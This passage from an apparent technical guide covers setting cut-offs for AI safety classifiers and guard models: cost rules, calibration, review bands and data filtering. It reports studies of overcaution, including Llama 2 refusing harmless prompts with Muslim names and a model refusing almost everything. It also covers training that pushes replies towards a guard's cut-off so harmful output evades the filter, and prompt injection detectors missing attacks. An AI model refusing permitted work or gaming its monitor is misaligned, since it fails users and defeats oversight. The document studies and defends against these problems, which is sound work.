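*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta trained extensively for safety. The researchers gave the models harmless sentences to complete, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to", and filled in names associated with different groups. One model completed the sentence for John with a flight to Hawaii, but for Mohammed it declined to make references to "harmful or violent acts". The researchers called this a harmful refusal because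 the refusal itself expresses a stereotype.

| Model size | Muslim names: refusals | Muslim names: harmful refusals | White American names: refusals | White American names: harmful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 22% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 13 billion parameters | 27% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 40% | 10% | 26% | 6% |

The first Llama model completed nearly all the sentences, but 6% of its answers were harmful. Llama 2 almost never gave a harmful answer, so the safety training did reduce that error. But it also made the model answer fewer harmless requests, and this affected people with Muslim names more than others. Meta did not publish the training data, so the study can't show whether wrong labels were responsible. Both 2024 studies also tested models that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

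### Over-refusal from correct labels

A model can learn to refuse too much even when every label is right. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to harmless cues in harmful prompts. If the training data contain many requests for help with killing people and few questions about killing a computer process, the word "killing" predicts refusal. In the paper, training on 248 harmless prompts built around the same cues led to far less over-refusal than training on about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples.

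López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, varied the training examples and measured both errors afterwards. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. They had the model write its own refusals to harmful political prompts. With one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of prompts produced no usable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%.

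Training on the more complete set raised refusals of manipulation requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, and the model's average rate of unsafe replies on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%. A developer who looked only at the first two results would miss this and call the training a success.

The researchers then added pairs of prompts on the same topic, one asking for manipulation and the other for something harmless. On new pairs, wrong refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. This suggests that harmless examples close to the harm threshold are especially valuable. Mislabelling one of them as harmful both removes an example of what the model should answer and adds an example of refusing it.

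The wording of refusals in training data also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models answered more harmless prompts that sound alarming when their training responses gave reasons for declining but did not explicitly refuse. Over-refusal is therefore not proof of bad labels, and a developer should check the mix and wording of the examples before relabelling anything.

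It may be possible to reduce both errors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and complied with 0.30%. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. However, the models differ in many ways besides their thresholds, so these results don't mean that a developer can reduce one error by moving a model's threshold without increasing the other.

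### Training a model against a filter

Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a language model to have fewer replies blocked by a guard model can push its replies towards the guard's cut-off score, where the guard is least reliable.

Suppose a guard has a cut-off of 0.5 and calibrated scores, so 90% of replies that score 0.9 are harmful. It blocks 100 replies that score 0.9, and 10 of those blocks are mistakes. The developer then trains the language model until its replies to the same prompts score 0.45. The guard now lets all 100 through, although 45 are harmful. Errors have risen from 10 to 45, even though the block rate has dropped to zero.

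Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, rewards replies that the guard can classify confidently as safe or unsafe, and adds a reward for helpfulness. They tested it on four models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Average harmfulness fell for all four, in one case from 0.19 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 3. Helpfulness rose significantly for two models and didn't change significantly for the others. Without the helpfulness reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything.

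These results support the method more than the argument behind it. Ball and Haupt compared their models with the untrained originals, not with models trained in the usual way to avoid the guard. They also didn't measure whether that usual training moves replies towards the cut-off. The possibility is still a good reason to check a trained model with a different classifier. For example, when the Qwen team used its guard as a training reward, it had other models judge safety and also tracked refusals (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*).

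### From costs to a threshold

If a developer can say how bad each error is, a short calculation gives the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Treating the item as harmful is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Treating it as harmless has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. The developer should treat it as harmful when the first cost is lower:

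(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Rearranging gives the cost rule:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If a false negative is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

| Cost of a false negative compared with a false positive | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One third as much | 0.75 |
| The same | 0.50 |
| 9 times as much | 0.10 |
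| 99 times as much | 0.01 |

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, a developer who keeps the default cut-off of 0.5 is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad. Many classifiers' scores aren't calibrated, so finding the right cut-off for them takes further work.

The cost of a wrong decision should include the benefits lost because of it. In their model of a filtered system, Ball and Haupt set the social cost of showing a harmful reply at 1 and the cost to a user of having a harmless reply blocked at λ, and let *u* be the value of a reply to the user. Showing a reply is then better than blocking it whenever *p* is below (*u* + λ) / (1 + λ). With λ at one ninth and *u* at zero, this is the threshold of 0.1 again. The threshold rises with the value of the reply, reaching 0.28 when *u* is 0.2.

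A developer should adjust for the relative seriousness of missed harms and false alarms only once. Suppose annotators mark an item harmful whenever they see a 10% chance of harm. A classifier trained on their labels learns how likely annotators are to mark an item, which is higher than the probability that the item is harmful. If the developer then sets the classifier's cut-off at 0.1, it applies its preference for caution twice and flags items with less than a 10% chance of harm. It is usually easier to ask annotators for their best judgment and make the adjustment in the cut-off.

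### Two filters and a million documents

Weighing false positives against missed harmful documents is especially important when harm is rare. For example, two filters might screen a million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. Filter A has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and filter B has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 950 | 800 |
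| Harmful documents missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 44% |

Filter A catches 150 more harmful documents and removes 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 60 for each additional catch. It is better only if missing a harmful document is worse than removing 60 harmless ones.

If Filter A flags everything that Filter B flags, the cost rule gives the same answer. Filter A then removes an additional 150 harmful and 8,991 harmless documents, so 1.6% of the additional documents are harmful. Removing them makes sense only if the threshold is below 1.6%, which again means that a miss is at least about 60 times as bad as a false positive.

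It also helps to compare each filter with having none. The next table measures total cost in wrongly removed documents.

| Cost of a miss | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong removal | 1,000 | 10,040 | 1,199 |
| 9 wrong removals | 9,000 | 10,440 | 2,799 |
| 100 wrong removals | 100,000 | 14,990 | 20,999 |

At a ratio of nine, Filter B is far better than no filter, while Filter A is worse than no filter despite its 95% recall. At a ratio of 100, Filter A is the best of the three options.

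The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 100,000 of the million documents were harmful, Filter A would catch 15,000 more of them than Filter B and remove 8,100 more harmless documents. Filter A would then be better as long as a miss was more than 0.54 times as bad as a wrong removal.

The same arithmetic applies to trained models. López-Ávila and colleagues' paired prompts reduced wrong refusals by 28.78 percentage points and correct refusals by 4.16. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the pairs are worth using unless a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. That ratio is higher if harmless requests are more common.

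### The case for putting recall first

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, argue that recall is the most important measure for safety, because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging harmless content. They ranked 14 guard models by their recall on 79,331 items. Qwen3Guard came first with 84%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 25% of the harmful items, which they consider inadequate whatever its precision.

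Harsh and colleagues have a point about recall when a guard works alone. A developer whose only safeguard misses three quarters of harmful requests has little protection, and some harms are irreversible, while a user whose harmless request is refused can often rephrase it or look elsewhere. But recall can't be the only criterion, since a guard that flags everything has perfect recall. The paper also reports other measures, including accuracy, by which Qwen3Guard ranks fifth.

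The benchmark contains 35,938 harmless items, 45% of the total. All come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with automated toxicity scores. The other three sources contain only harmful items, so no guard can produce a false positive on them. The published recall and precision imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the harmless items.

This rate may be too pessimistic, because no person labelled those items harmless. Harsh and colleagues counted an item as harmless if its highest toxicity score was 0.5 or lower. With a cutoff of 0.4, more than half of the harmless items would have counted as harmful, and Qwen3Guard's precision would have risen from 69% to 90%. Some of its "false positives" may therefore be reasonable.

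The choice between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes shows how the argument depends on the share of harmful items in the data. Harsh and colleagues in effect used strict mode, since they counted "controversial" items as unsafe. Loose mode would have reduced recall to 47% but raised precision to 89%, with a false positive rate of about 7%. They argue that strict mode's additional catches outweigh its additional false positives. On their data, strict mode catches 16,151 more harmful items and wrongly flags 14,054 more harmless ones, so it is better if a miss is at least 0.87 times as bad as a wrong flag.

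At the same rates, if 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, strict mode catches 42 of them and flags about 437 harmless requests. Loose mode catches 23 and flags about 65. Strict mode is then better only if a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a wrong flag. That may be true of instructions for a bomb, but it is hard to defend for profanity, one of the benchmark's eight categories.

Wrong labels can also make recall look worse than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by another guard's developers, examines 1,420 of that guard's apparent failures. It concludes that cautious annotators often label borderline items harmful, which makes a guard seem to miss more than it does, but that most of the guard's false positives were real errors. The developers benefit from this conclusion because correcting the labels improves their guard's results. The conclusion also doesn't hold everywhere. When Ferrao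 and colleagues had students relabel borderline prompts, slightly more moved from safe to harmful than from harmful to safe.

Developers should prioritize recall when a miss could be catastrophic, when the classifier is the last safeguard, or when harm is common in the data. In other cases, they need to weigh missed harms against wrong refusals, and they should measure wrong refusals separately for different groups of users. A seemingly tolerable overall false positive rate of 5% could mean 2% for nine tenths of users and 32% for the rest, who would have about one in three harmless requests refused.

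### Why developers notice misses more

A wrong removal usually leaves no visible evidence, unlike a harmful reply, which somebody can save, report and publish. Nobody sees the answer a model would have given if a document had stayed in its training data, and a user who gets a refusal may assume the request really was against the rules. The loss is also often spread across thousands of people, none of whom loses enough to complain.

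Safety tests can add to this imbalance. The researchers in the Llama 2 study ran its outputs through the same kind of toxicity classifier that Meta had used, and it rated all of them non-toxic, including the refusals that stereotyped people called Mohammed. A test with only harmful prompts can't detect over-refusal. A developer can correct for this by regularly reading a random sample of what its filters remove and testing the model on harmless prompts, including ones that mention different groups.

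### Different costs for different harms

A single ratio for weighing false negatives against false positives treats all harms alike. In the audit of Anthropic's data, crowdworkers' attempts to provoke the model ranged from a question about alphabet soup to prompts about violent crime. The dataset has no severity labels, so all these attempts count equally in training. False positives also differ in severity. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that refusing every prompt with the word "killing" is annoying, whereas refusing prompts that mention certain groups can reinforce inequality.

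A developer with severity labels can use a separate threshold for each level. It might decide that a miss is as bad as one wrong refusal for minor harm, 9 for moderate harm and 99 for severe harm, which gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. It would then allow a mild insult with a 20% chance of being harmful but flag a request with a 2% chance of helping someone cause mass casualties.

Separate thresholds for many categories can produce more false positives than expected. If a developer runs 19 category classifiers, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, together they will flag about 17% of harmless items. The developer should measure this combined rate as well as the rate for each category.

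Which errors matter more also depends on the product. A general assistant may reasonably help with a persuasive political speech, while a public body may want its own assistant to refuse. The two products could use the same classifier with different thresholds, or different labelling rules if their operators disagree about what counts as harm.

### When nobody can name the costs

Few developers can say exactly how many wrong refusals are as bad as one dangerous reply, but often they don't need to. To choose between Filters A and B, they only have to decide whether a miss is more or less than 60 times as bad as a wrong removal. If everyone's estimate is between 5 and 30, Filter B is the right choice even though they disagree on the number.

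Another approach is to cap one error and minimise the other. A cap of 5,000 lost harmless documents would rule out Filter A, and a cap of 100 missed harmful documents would rule out Filter B. It makes sense to cap whichever error has a natural limit, such as the number of blocked requests that staff can review or the number of severe misses that the company could accept. The developer can also cap the error rate for each group of users, so that a low average doesn't hide a high rate for some groups.

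A cap still implies how many harmless documents a developer will remove to catch one more harmful one. The developer that rejects Filter B has accepted a ratio of about 60 to 1, whether or not anyone did the calculation. Ball and Haupt faced a similar problem when they designed their training reward. They didn't know how much worse one error was than the other, so they left this out, and their reward treats the errors as equally bad. A developer should work out the ratio that its cap implies and ask whether it would defend that number in public.

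A person can sometimes make the decision on uncertain items. Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative has a loss of 9 and a review has a loss of 0.2. If reviewers are always right, review has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of harm is between about 0.02 and 0.8. This range is wide because the loss from a review is small compared with the loss from either error. With millions of items, the developer would soon run out of reviewers and have to save them for the items where a wrong decision has the highest expected loss.

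## Choosing the cut-off score of a classifier

A developer who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false positive should treat an item as harmful if it has at least a 10% chance of being harmful. The right cut-off score may be far from 0.1, because the share of harmful items among those a classifier scores at 0.1 may be 2% or 40%. The developer can choose a cut-off by looking at how labelled items score, or can adjust the scores to match the actual frequency of harm and then use 0.1.

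### Where the score comes from

A conventional classifier ends in a layer that turns a text into one number between 0 and 1. Most guard models are language models, which produce words, so the developer has to derive a score from the probability of a word. In *OpenGuardrails*, the guard's verdict begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model produces a word, it computes a number called a logit for every word it could choose, and a higher logit makes a word more likely. The score compares two of these:

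p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Here z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the two words. Logits of 2 and 1 give a p_unsafe of 0.73, and so do logits of 12 and 11, since only the difference matters. The guard flags the text if p_unsafe is at least the cut-off τ.

The formula leaves out every other word the model could have started its answer with. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 2%, "safe" 1% and other words 97%, the score is 0.67, although the model was unlikely to give either verdict. A developer should check the combined probability of the two words before trusting the score.

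*OpenGuardrails* suggests cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, labelled low, medium and high. The labels are confusing because the paper also describes high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of harm, which requires a low cut-off. An administrator who picks "high" to be cautious could get the least strict setting.

The paper also argues that developers can't tune Qwen3Guard this way because its output starts with a fixed phrase rather than the verdict. That seems too strong. *SEA-SafeguardBench* scored Qwen3Guard and other guards by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and a developer can do this wherever the verdict appears.

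Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Safety-Flag*, general-purpose models rated their own confidence from 1 to 10, and these ratings matched their accuracy better than word probabilities did. But a ten-point scale allows few possible cut-offs. Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict can have even fewer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested one such guard and found 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

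### Six cut-offs for the same 50 items

Suppose a classifier gives these scores to 50 labelled items:

| Items | Scores |
|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.72, 0.56, 0.42, 0.27, 0.12, 0.03 |
| 40 harmless | 0.85, 0.76, 0.64, 0.38, 0.35, 0.31, 0.24, 0.21, 0.19, 0.17, 0.15, 0.13, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, and 20 scores below 0.03 |

Six common methods choose six different cut-offs:

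| Method | Cut-off | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed false positive rate: catch as much as possible while flagging at most 5% of harmless items | 0.72 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| Default | 0.50 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Best F1: maximise the F1 score | 0.42 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Youden index: maximise recall minus the false positive rate | 0.27 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 40 |
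| Fixed recall: flag as little as possible while catching at least 90% of harmful items | 0.12 | 9 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| Lowest score of any known harmful item | 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 40 |

The default cut-off of 0.5 is right if the scores are calibrated and missing a harmful item is as bad as flagging a harmless one. Here it is a poor choice because a cut-off of 0.42 catches one more harmful item without flagging any more harmless ones. Developers usually make this mistake because they never look at the scores.

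**Maximising F1** implicitly sets how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, and this ratio depends on how good the classifier is. F1 is twice the number of harmful items caught, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item, with probability *p* of being harmful, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so with calibrated scores the best cut-off is half the best F1. In the example the best F1 is 0.70, so the cut-off is 0.35 and a miss counts as about 1.9 times as bad as a false positive. With a much worse classifier, whose best F1 is 0.20, the cut-off would be 0.10 and the ratio 9. A developer who changes classifiers and maximises F1 again therefore changes this ratio, probably without meaning to.

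**The Youden index** also gives misses and false positives relative weights, in a ratio equal to the number of harmless items divided by the number of harmful ones. With 10 harmful and 40 harmless items, each harmful item caught adds 10 percentage points to recall and each harmless item flagged adds 2.5 points to the false positive rate, so one miss counts as much as four false positives. If 5% of items were harmful, one miss would count as much as 19 false positives, so the index can produce many false positives where harm is rare.

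**A fixed false positive rate** suits a developer who knows how many wrong blocks users will tolerate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, supports it in principle. As *Safety Reconstructed* explains, if the developer knew exactly how likely each text was among harmful texts and among harmless ones, a cut-off on the ratio of the two would give the highest possible recall for a given false positive rate. But keeping to a fixed rate can mean missing harmful items that a slightly higher rate would catch. In the example, relaxing the limit slightly would catch two more harmful items and add one false positive, so a developer who keeps it is treating one false positive as worse than two misses. The limit may also fail to hold on new data. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports that cut-offs set for a 5% false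 positive rate gave rates between 2.6% and 27.0% on another benchmark, depending on the model.

**A fixed recall** limits misses but not false positives. In the example, the cut-off that reaches 90% recall catches one more harmful item than the Youden cut-off and produces six more false positives. A fixed-recall cut-off also depends on the few harmful items with the lowest scores, which are the most likely to be mislabelled.

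Setting the cut-off at **the lowest score of any known harmful item** treats a single miss as worse than any number of false positives. It also makes the cut-off depend on a single item. If the item at 0.03 turned out to be mislabelled, the cut-off would rise to 0.12 and false positives would drop from 20 to 12.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) compared the last of these methods with the Youden index. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

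| Classifier | Youden cut-off | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Lowest harmful score | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

For BERT, lowering the cut-off to catch the last 14 harmful items also meant flagging 53 more harmless ones. The paper calls the lower cut-off a "zero-miss safety guarantee on the observed dataset", but that guarantee doesn't extend to other data. Among 10,000 other prompts labelled harmful, some scored between 0.002 and 0.070, so all three classifiers would have missed them at either cut-off.

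### Counting the costs directly

A developer who can estimate how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm doesn't need any of these methods. The developer can weight the errors at each cut-off by how bad they are, add them up, as with Filters A and B, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. This works even if the scores are not calibrated. In the example, the best cut-off is 0.42 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.27 if a miss is four times as bad, 0.12 if seven times and 0.03 if nine times.

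The developer has to base the calculation on the mix of items the classifier will be used on, which may not be 20% harmful as in the example. If only 50 of 1,000 items were harmful, and the recall and false positive rate at each cut-off stayed the same, a cut-off of 0.42 would miss 15 harmful items and flag about 71 harmless ones. Counting each missed harmful item as nine flagged harmless ones gives a weighted total of about 206. A cut-off of 0.03 would miss no harmful items but flag 475 harmless ones, for a total of 475. With the same nine-to-one weighting, the developer should now choose 0.42 instead of 0.03, because it gives the lowest total of all the cut-offs.

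### How the default performs

*SEA-SafeguardBench* tested three models at a range of cut-offs. Two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, were trained as guards. Their F1 scores peaked at a cut-off of around 0.1 and fell as the cut-off rose, so a cut-off of 0.5 understated how well both could perform.

If the guards' scores were calibrated, a best cut-off of 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2. Both guards separate harmful from harmless text far better than that, so they must be giving many harmful items scores that are much too low.

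The third model was Gemma-3 27B, a general model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard. Changing the cut-off hardly affected its results, and it tended to flag too much at every setting. A developer who wants fewer false positives from such a model has to change its instructions or choose another model.

Two studies of related classifiers also found problems with a cut-off of 0.5. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a classifier for malicious prompts on kinds of data it had not been trained on. Over all the data, the best F1 was 0.848, at a cut-off of 0.01, compared with 0.793 at 0.5. The best cut-off for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so replacing 0.5 with another single cut-off for all of them would not have helped much.

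Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow an outsider's instructions. At a cut-off of 0.5, both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed more than 90% of attacks, while flagging 10% and 14% of harmless inputs. A developer could not have known this from the cut-off alone. The test was deliberately hard and consisted mostly of one kind of attack, so these rates don't predict how the detectors would perform in ordinary use.

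### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the items that score 0.7 are harmful. The usual measure of how far a classifier is from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, so a score of 0.97 means 97% confidence that an item is harmful, and a score of 0.12 means 88% confidence that it is harmless. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are correct:

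ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 80 are correct, and another 100 with an average confidence of 65%, of which 60 are correct. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, and the ECE is their average, 10%.

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. The guards were generally overconfident. On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

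Good classification doesn't ensure good calibration. On prompts disguised to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error of 34.9%. Conversely, in *Safety-Flag*, the general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but missed 54% of harmful items, the most of the five. Calibration makes a score easier to interpret, but the developer still has to check how well the score separates harmful items from harmless ones.

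### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest fix. The developer divides both logits by a number T, called the temperature, before computing the score. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. The developer chooses the T that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability on a set of labelled items that the classifier was not trained on.

We use the scores 0.97 and 0.12 from the example, with T = 3. For any score *s*, the difference between the two logits is log(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

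| Original score | Difference between logits | Divided by 3 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.12 | −1.99 | −0.66 | 0.34 |

Temperature scaling doesn't move either score across 0.5, so it can't change any decision made at that cut-off. It also keeps the scores in the same order, so a developer who then chooses a new cut-off by F1 or the Youden index will flag the same items as before. Scaling matters when the developer sets the cut-off according to how serious a missed item is relative to a false alarm. At a cut-off of 0.3, for instance, the item that scored 0.12 before scaling would now be flagged.

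Lan and colleagues' results show both effects. The larger Prompt Guard missed 39,119 attacks. Scaling raised their average score from 0.01 to 0.29, but the guard still missed all of them at a cut-off of 0.5.

How well temperature scaling works depends on the data used to fit T. *Safety-Flag* fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of its items and tested it on the other half, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. For judging replies, this lowered average ECE by only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine guards and raised it for the ninth. A developer should therefore fit T on labelled items from its own product if it can.

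Temperature scaling also can't correct a guard that is biased towards one verdict, as the two guards with their best F1 near 0.1 appear to be. Contextual calibration estimates this bias from the guard's output on an empty input. Llama Guard 3 gave a single-space prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. The method divides each verdict's probability by the one for the empty input, and the results can then be rescaled to add up to 1. Unlike temperature scaling, this can reverse a verdict. If a prompt originally scores 0.20, "unsafe" becomes 0.20 / 0.095 = 2.11 and "safe" becomes 0.80 / 0.905 = 0.88, for a new score of 0.70.

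Contextual calibration needs no labelled data, but it is risky. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced the average error on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On replies, it raised the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard, from 11.4% to 33.3%. The method relies on the guard's output for an empty input, which is an unusual thing to classify and may reveal little about how the guard treats real text. A developer needs some labelled items to check whether the method has helped, and could also use them to fit a temperature.

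Even calibrated scores become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on data that are half harmful, then uses it where 5% of items are harmful. On the calibration data, a score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. At the new base rate the odds are 19 times lower, or 9 to 19, so the probability of harm is 32%. The developer can easily make this correction if they know both base rates and the harmful and harmless items are otherwise of the same kinds as before. *Safety Reconstructed* uses a guard that flags any text that fits the label "unsafe" better than "safe", and acknowledges that this rule assumes the two are equally common.

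### The filter and the model behind it

A guard usually screens prompts for a model that also refuses some requests. The best cut-off for the guard alone may be too strict for the two together, because the model would have refused some of the harmful prompts anyway.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) studied such a system in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They used Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers a developer's question with a probability, to screen 720 harmful and 250 safe prompts for a small Qwen model. Without a guard, the Qwen model failed to answer 193 of the harmful prompts and 3 of the safe ones. Jev's best cut-off was 0.60 for classifying prompts and 0.74 for the whole system of Jev and Qwen.

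The model's own refusals may explain only part of this difference, because the two figures use different measures. The first is F1 for harmful prompts. The second is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe prompts, which gives more weight to errors on the smaller group of safe prompts and so favours a higher cut-off. Whatever the exact numbers, a developer should choose the cut-off by what reaches the user, and choose it again when the model behind the guard changes.

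In the same study, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.765 reduced the share of safe prompts the system refused from 10.8% to 4.0%, but increased the share of harmful prompts it answered from 2.4% to 4.6%. A prompt counted as answered if the reply did not look like a refusal, so an answer was not necessarily harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts and found 6 of them safe.

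### Separate cut-offs for separate harms

Different kinds of harm may need separate cut-offs even if a miss is equally bad for each, because classifiers can score some kinds higher than others. Jev gave harmful prompts an average score of 0.98 on AdvBench, a collection of blunt requests, and 0.87 on XSTest. Raising the cut-off let through many more of the harmful XSTest prompts but hardly affected the results on AdvBench. A developer who had tested only on AdvBench would have thought the exact cut-off unimportant.

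The score in *OpenGuardrails* compares "safe" with "unsafe" and doesn't measure how likely each category is. A developer who wants a cut-off of 0.1 for weapons and 0.5 for profanity could send the text twice, with one category switched on each time, but this doubles the computation. The alternative is a classifier that scores each category.

Separate cut-offs also need more labelled data. If a category has only 20 harmful examples and the classifier catches 18, the measured recall of 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. It makes sense to start with a shared cut-off and give a category its own only when it has enough examples and there is a clear reason, such as misses in that category doing much more harm.

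### A band for human review

A developer can use two cut-offs instead of one, blocking items that score at or above the higher cut-off, allowing those that score below the lower one and sending the rest to human reviewers. In the example with 50 items, suppose the developer blocks items that score 0.72 or higher and allows those that score below 0.12. Reviewers then receive 14 items, 4 of them harmful. If they make no mistakes, the system catches 9 harmful items and wrongly flags 2 harmless ones. A single cut-off of 0.12 catches the same 9 but wrongly flags 12. If reviewers are wrong about a fifth of the items they see, the system catches 8.2 harmful items and wrongly flags 4 harmless ones on average.

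If the scores are calibrated, the developer can calculate the edges of the band sent to reviewers from the harm done by each kind of error and the expense of a review. Otherwise the developer can try different edges on labelled items and see how many items each choice sends to reviewers. *OpenGuardrails* objects that a middle category raises the cost of review, and prefers a single adjustable cut-off. A single cut-off is reasonable for a product with no reviewers, but it leaves the classifier to decide doubtful items.

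The band helps only if the classifier's mistakes fall inside it. *Safety-Flag* calculated what would happen if people took over the half of the items that each model was least confident about. Every model had a lower error rate on the remaining half, but the size of the improvement varied widely. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that the guards it examined often gave extreme scores to items that people had labelled "sensitive" because they were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Many of these items would fall outside the band and never reach a person, even though they are the ones a developer would most want a person to see.

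Lan and colleagues sent the inputs that the detectors were least certain about to a reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and increased the number until the system missed no more than 1% of attacks. They had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs, because the detectors had passed so many attacks with high confidence. The system also wrongly flagged 41–46% of harmless inputs. Decisions on the reviewed inputs can only be as accurate as the reviewer, and the researchers had set its cut-off at 0.05 to avoid misses. On the data used to choose that cut-off, the reviewer flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs.

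In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, the band also did less well than it first seemed to. For prompts that scored between 0.30 and 0.90, the Qwen model wrote a reply and Jev checked it. The system refused 4.0% of safe prompts, compared with 10.8% for a single cut-off of 0.5, but answered 5.6% of harmful ones. A single cut-off of 0.765 refused the same share of safe prompts and answered only 4.6% of harmful ones. After the researchers narrowed the band to 0.60–0.80 and adjusted the check on replies, the system answered 3.9% of harmful prompts. When they chose cut-offs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the best band had zero width, making it a single cut-off.

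A human reviewer might have added more, because Jev was both the filter and the second check. One of the researchers read the 13 replies that the second check had blocked and found that 6 were safe. Before paying for reviewers, a developer should compare the band with the best single cut-off at the same rate of wrong refusals. If it uses a band, it should also send reviewers a random sample of the items outside it, because that is where the classifier's confident mistakes are.

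## Setting the threshold for removing pretraining data

A data filter's cut-off score takes much longer to test than a guard model's. A developer can change a guard model's cut-off in a minute and see the effect the same day, but the effect of a filter's cut-off appears only in a model trained on the filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a corpus of about 410 million documents, and training one fairly small model took about five days on 128 high-end processors. Few developers have the time and hardware to repeat that for ten cut-offs.

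Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are also harder to undo than a guard's mistakes. If a guard wrongly blocks a question about vaccines, the developer can raise the cut-off so that the next user gets an answer. But a model trained without most of the text on vaccines will answer such questions poorly until the developer trains it on that text.

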